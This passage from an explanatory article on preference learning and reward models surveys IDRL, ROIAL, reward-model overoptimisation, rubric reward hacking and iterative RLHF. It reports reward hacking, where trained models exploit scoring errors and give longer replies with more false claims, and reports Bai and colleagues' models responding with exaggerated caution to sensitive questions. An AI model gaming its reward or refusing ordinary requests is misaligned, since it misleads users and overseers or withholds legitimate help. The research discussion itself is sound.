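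Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL against rules that included information gain about the whole reward function. The simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program answered 20 questions by rating short clips. The table gives the regret of the policy that each rule led to:

| Rule for choosing questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
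| Most information about the whole function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

This experiment compares the two views using equal numbers of questions, and the results strongly favor the view that accuracy near the best options is enough. The other rules spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts that made no difference to the policy. IDRL's learned reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall, which is what supporters of that view would predict.

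But those answers were ratings, and the results with comparisons are less impressive. In a driving simulation, IDRL was only slightly better than choosing questions by information gain about the whole function. Across eight other robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average, but it did only about as well as the other rules in some tasks and worse than random questions in a few. It is also slow, taking about 40 hours to run the corridor experiments when the other rules took two or three, though that matters little if human time is the scarce resource.

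### What a narrow search misses

The food example also shows the problem with the method. Suppose someone removes a wall and the robot can now reach the pear. It has never asked about pears, so it cannot tell whether to make the detour, or even whether the person is allergic to them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward function that carries over to others, and they suggest choosing questions with a range of environments in mind.

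A narrow search can also fail before anything changes. Suppose the buyer follows the Bradley–Terry model and the best house's utility is 1 higher than the current leader's. She will pick the wrong house 27% of the time, and a program that drops every loser would then discard the best one. Asking three times and taking the majority only lowers that risk to 18%. CLEO's stuck runs had a similar cause. Optimism and random draws both reduce the risk by sending the program back to options it hasn't properly ruled out, but each return uses up a question.

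Avoiding very bad options requires different knowledge of a person's preferences than finding the best one. An agent can find a buyer a good house without knowing whether she hates damp more than noise. But if the agent has to choose for her quickly from the houses that are left, knowing what she couldn't live with may be more useful than knowing her favourite.

### Mapping a region and avoiding the rest

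In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) tried to learn most of a person's utility function while avoiding low-utility options. They worked with an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that moves the legs of people who can't walk unaided. Earlier work had searched for each user's favourite gait, a goal Li and colleagues call "optimization". They call their own goal "understanding", because they wanted to know why people prefer some gaits to others.

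The 1,750 gaits differed in step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and tilts. After trying a gait, the user rated it very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also say whether it was better than the one before. "Very bad" meant that the user felt unsafe or never wanted to repeat the gait. Comparisons alone could not have shown which gaits were very bad, since the better of two may still be dangerous.

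The program chooses each gait in four steps:

1. It fits a Gaussian process to all the labels and comparisons so far.
2. It picks 500 gaits at random.
3. It discards those that look very bad, meaning those whose estimated utility plus λ standard deviations is below the boundary.
4. Of the rest, it picks the one expected to reveal most about the whole utility function.

The constant λ sets how cautious the program is. In the trials with people it was 0.45, so the program would still allow a gait it estimated to be 0.4 standard deviations below the boundary. Li and colleagues considered an occasional uncomfortable gait acceptable, but this setting would be reckless if a gait could seriously injure someone. In simulations with a more cautious setting, the program visited the bad region less often and predicted preferences outside it about as well as a program that could ask about anything.

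Three people without disabilities each tried 40 gaits, 30 to train the model and 10 to test it. Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the user's own. That is easy to achieve, because always guessing "neutral" would be within one category of every label except "very bad", and the test left out gaits that the model predicted would be very bad. Still, the 30 training gaits were less than 2% of the total. The learned functions also showed that all three users disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and tilt but disagreed about step length and duration, which a search for each user's favourite gait would have missed.

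Li and colleagues say that ROIAL gives up some detail around the best gait, but they didn't measure how much worse this would make its recommendations. Its treatment of the bad region is still a useful compromise, because to avoid bad gaits the program has to learn where they begin but doesn't have to rank them.

### When a strong optimiser searches for the top

A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of replies, whereas an estate agent has only a few hundred houses to search. Training pushes the language model towards the replies that the reward model scores highest, so it will find scoring errors that would not come up in a search of so few options.

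Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human answers were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the person. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then searched for replies that a smaller model scored highly, and scored those replies with the gold model.

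The simplest search is best-of-n, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Gao and colleagues measured how far a search had moved from the original language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of 1 and 0.2, the true reward rises until d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 replies. It then falls, and by a d of 5 the whole gain is gone. The learned reward kept rising in the meantime, so a developer watching only that number would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

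Ordinary noise explains part of the gap between learned and true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. Replies that score 3 above average then have true rewards that average only 1.5 above average. True reward would still rise with learned reward, but half as fast, so this kind of noise can't explain why true reward eventually falls, as Gao and colleagues note.

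Rare but large errors can make a search pick a terrible reply even when the reward model ranks almost all pairs correctly. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is terrible but the model scores it above everything else, and the model is otherwise perfect. It ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring of 10 replies will produce a terrible one about once in a thousand searches, but choosing from 10,000 will produce one 63% of the time. A test set of ordinary comparisons would almost certainly miss the problem.

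Theory for best-of-n supports this. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), the bound on regret grows with the reward model's largest error, so a small average error does not guarantee low regret. The paper also finds that a softer search, which favours high-scoring replies without always taking the top one, can reduce the damage when the reward model is poor.

More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

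σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all replies that are possible answers to a given request. With p at 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on what the data can support from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. That is 500 times the data for a gain of 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law over the same range of M, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters as the judge. For the smallest reward model they trained, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward. ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but √M explained only 80%. The practical advice is to let K grow with the logarithm of M, because searching harder exploits errors that the data can't correct and searching less hard wastes data.

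The law applies only when the choice of pairs doesn't depend on how good the replies are. A learner that asked mostly about the best replies might do better than the law implies, but Aouad and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Errors among the highest-scored answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors at the top do most of the harm. Their model gives each reply a quality between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the original language model's replies that it beats. The reward model also assigns values spread evenly from 0 to 1, but possibly in the wrong order. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is its learned reward and a smaller β means a stronger search. The average quality after training is

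∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of a reply with learned reward u. The exponential gives the top enormous weight. With β at 0.1, 63% of the trained model's replies come from the tenth with the highest learned reward, and less than 1% come from the bottom half.

The formula gives the following chances that a reply from the trained model beats one from the original model:

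| Errors in the reward model | KL 0.65 | KL 1.3 | KL 2.0 | KL 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Top tenth correct, the rest in reverse order | 49% | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| Top tenth in reverse order, the rest correct | 80% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| Top half in reverse order, the rest correct | 63% | 60% | 55% | 52% |

The second row shows that learning only the top can be enough when the search is strong, since a reward model that ranks nine tenths of the replies backwards does nearly as well as a perfect one. With a weak search, the same model does slightly worse than no training at all, because many replies still come from the part it gets wrong. The last row shows the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

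The third row fits Zhang and colleagues' account less well. They describe the central problem as telling excellent replies from merely great ones. In their own model, getting the top tenth completely backwards never costs more than ten percentage points, since any reply in that tenth beats at least 90% of the original ones. The serious damage comes from mediocre replies that score as if they were excellent. (If true utility rises steeply at the very top, as it might for a medical diagnosis, the order there matters more.)

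The second row also depends on more information about bad replies than it seems to. The reward model may rank bad replies backwards, but it never puts one in the top tenth. To achieve that, a learner has to identify each bad reply as bad, which it can't learn to do from comparisons among good replies alone.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used rubrics, lists of criteria that one language model writes and another checks. They improved each rubric by showing the first model two replies and asking what distinguished them. Using one pair of great replies instead of one pair of good ones raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 33.5% to 36.8% on general requests, and from 22.4% to 26.5% on medical ones. Four varied pairs of great replies raised it to 39.7% and 34.4%, respectively. With the better rubrics, the models also trained for longer before their quality fell.

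Accuracy in ranking strong replies explains only part of how well the trained models performed. Rubrics from one pair of great replies ranked strong replies correctly 45.8% of the time, against 42.2% for rubrics from one pair of good replies, with ties counted as errors. Making the four great pairs more varied lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 47.9%, but the trained models improved. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the experiments provide little evidence about human preferences.

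Rubrics also tend to include few criteria about what makes an answer bad. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria and found that about 90% reward a reply for containing something. After training, replies met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but their share of the criteria that reward avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The replies also became longer and contained more false claims. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it from a reward based on detailed criteria for good answers and very few for bad ones.

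### Asking again where the search has gone

An optimiser looks for the options with the highest learned utility, which may be far from the options the person would most prefer. The most important comparisons to ask the person about are therefore those involving options the optimiser has just found, and the developer can't know what these are until the search has begun.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dealt with this by collecting comparisons in rounds. They trained the best language model they could, had people compare its replies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and used the combined set to train a new reward model and a new language model.

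Another experiment tested whether the fresh comparisons helped because they were fresh or only because they added data. One language model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies from early models. Another learned from the same number, split evenly between early models, best-of-n searches and the latest trained models. People clearly preferred the second model. This is some of the best evidence for mixing comparisons of near-best replies with comparisons of ordinary ones, because real people made the comparisons and both datasets were the same size.

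Comparisons between the best options are also harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of people's choices between early replies, 70% between best-of-n replies and 67% between replies from the latest models. Each answer about the best options is noisier evidence of what the person prefers, which offsets some of the benefit of asking about them.

The same project ran into trouble where its data covered only bad replies. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues had people choose the more harmful of two replies to a dangerous request. From these comparisons, the reward model learned what to avoid but nothing about what a thoughtful answer would look like. At one stage, many of the trained models responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed displeasure.

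Later work confirmed the value of fresh comparisons, though with a model as the judge. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), three rounds of new comparisons led to better replies than training on a fixed set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses more targeted comparisons, between the behaviour the current reward function leads to and that of a trusted reference policy. A house designer could do the same by showing the buyer the program's latest design next to an ordinary house. If she prefers the ordinary one, the learned function is wrong about the design it led the program to choose. Under certain conditions, the total regret of the paper's method is within a constant factor of the best earlier guarantee.

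Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for errors before the optimiser does. Their method, REFORM, works in five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the comparisons as usual.
2. Take the 5% of comparisons that it predicts most confidently, since these have a large influence on what it learns.
3. For each of these, have a well-behaved language model write a good reply, steering each word towards a low reward. Have a badly behaved one write a bad reply, steering each word towards a high reward.
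4. Keep the new good replies that score below the original bad one, and the new bad replies that score above the original good one.
5. Add these pairs to the data in the correct order, and train the reward model again.

An optimiser would exploit bad replies with high scores and never find good replies with low scores. On average, the retrained models coped better than before when Pathmanathan and Huang padded replies with extra words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them, but slightly worse with capital letters. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test comparisons, so the drops amount to three answers and nine, and may be due to chance.

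But no person checked the new pairs. If the well-behaved model sometimes writes a bad reply, the method trains the reward model to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the examples, and say that the search can't find every error.

### A test of both views

The experiments so far each cover part of the question. Lindner and colleagues measured regret with equal numbers of questions but never changed the environment. Li and colleagues learned a function that should still apply after such a change, but they measured the accuracy of its predictions rather than its regret. Bai and colleagues gave both methods equal budgets and asked real people, but they did not change the kind of request.

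To settle the matter, researchers would give three learners the same features, the same way of fitting weights and the same number of answers, say 20, 40 and 80. One learner would ask only about likely favourites, one would ask whatever revealed most about the whole function, and one would mix the two. The researchers would measure each learner's regret on the original houses, then remove the favourite, cut the buyer's budget, add houses from another district, and measure regret again before asking the buyer anything more. They should report the worst regret as well as the average, because a learner that is usually right may still recommend a house the buyer can't live in.

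Researchers should also count how many further questions each learner needs to recover. If ten are enough, an agent who can call the buyer has little reason to learn her whole utility function in advance. When a reward model is in the middle of training, nobody is available to answer further questions, so the relevant measure is the regret before any are asked.

Whether accuracy near the best options is enough depends on how often the options change, so neither view is likely to be right in every case. In the ten-house example, the function that swaps the top two houses loses 1 whenever the best house is available, and the function that is right only about the best house loses 8 whenever that house is unavailable. The second function is the better choice only if the best house is available more than eight times out of nine.
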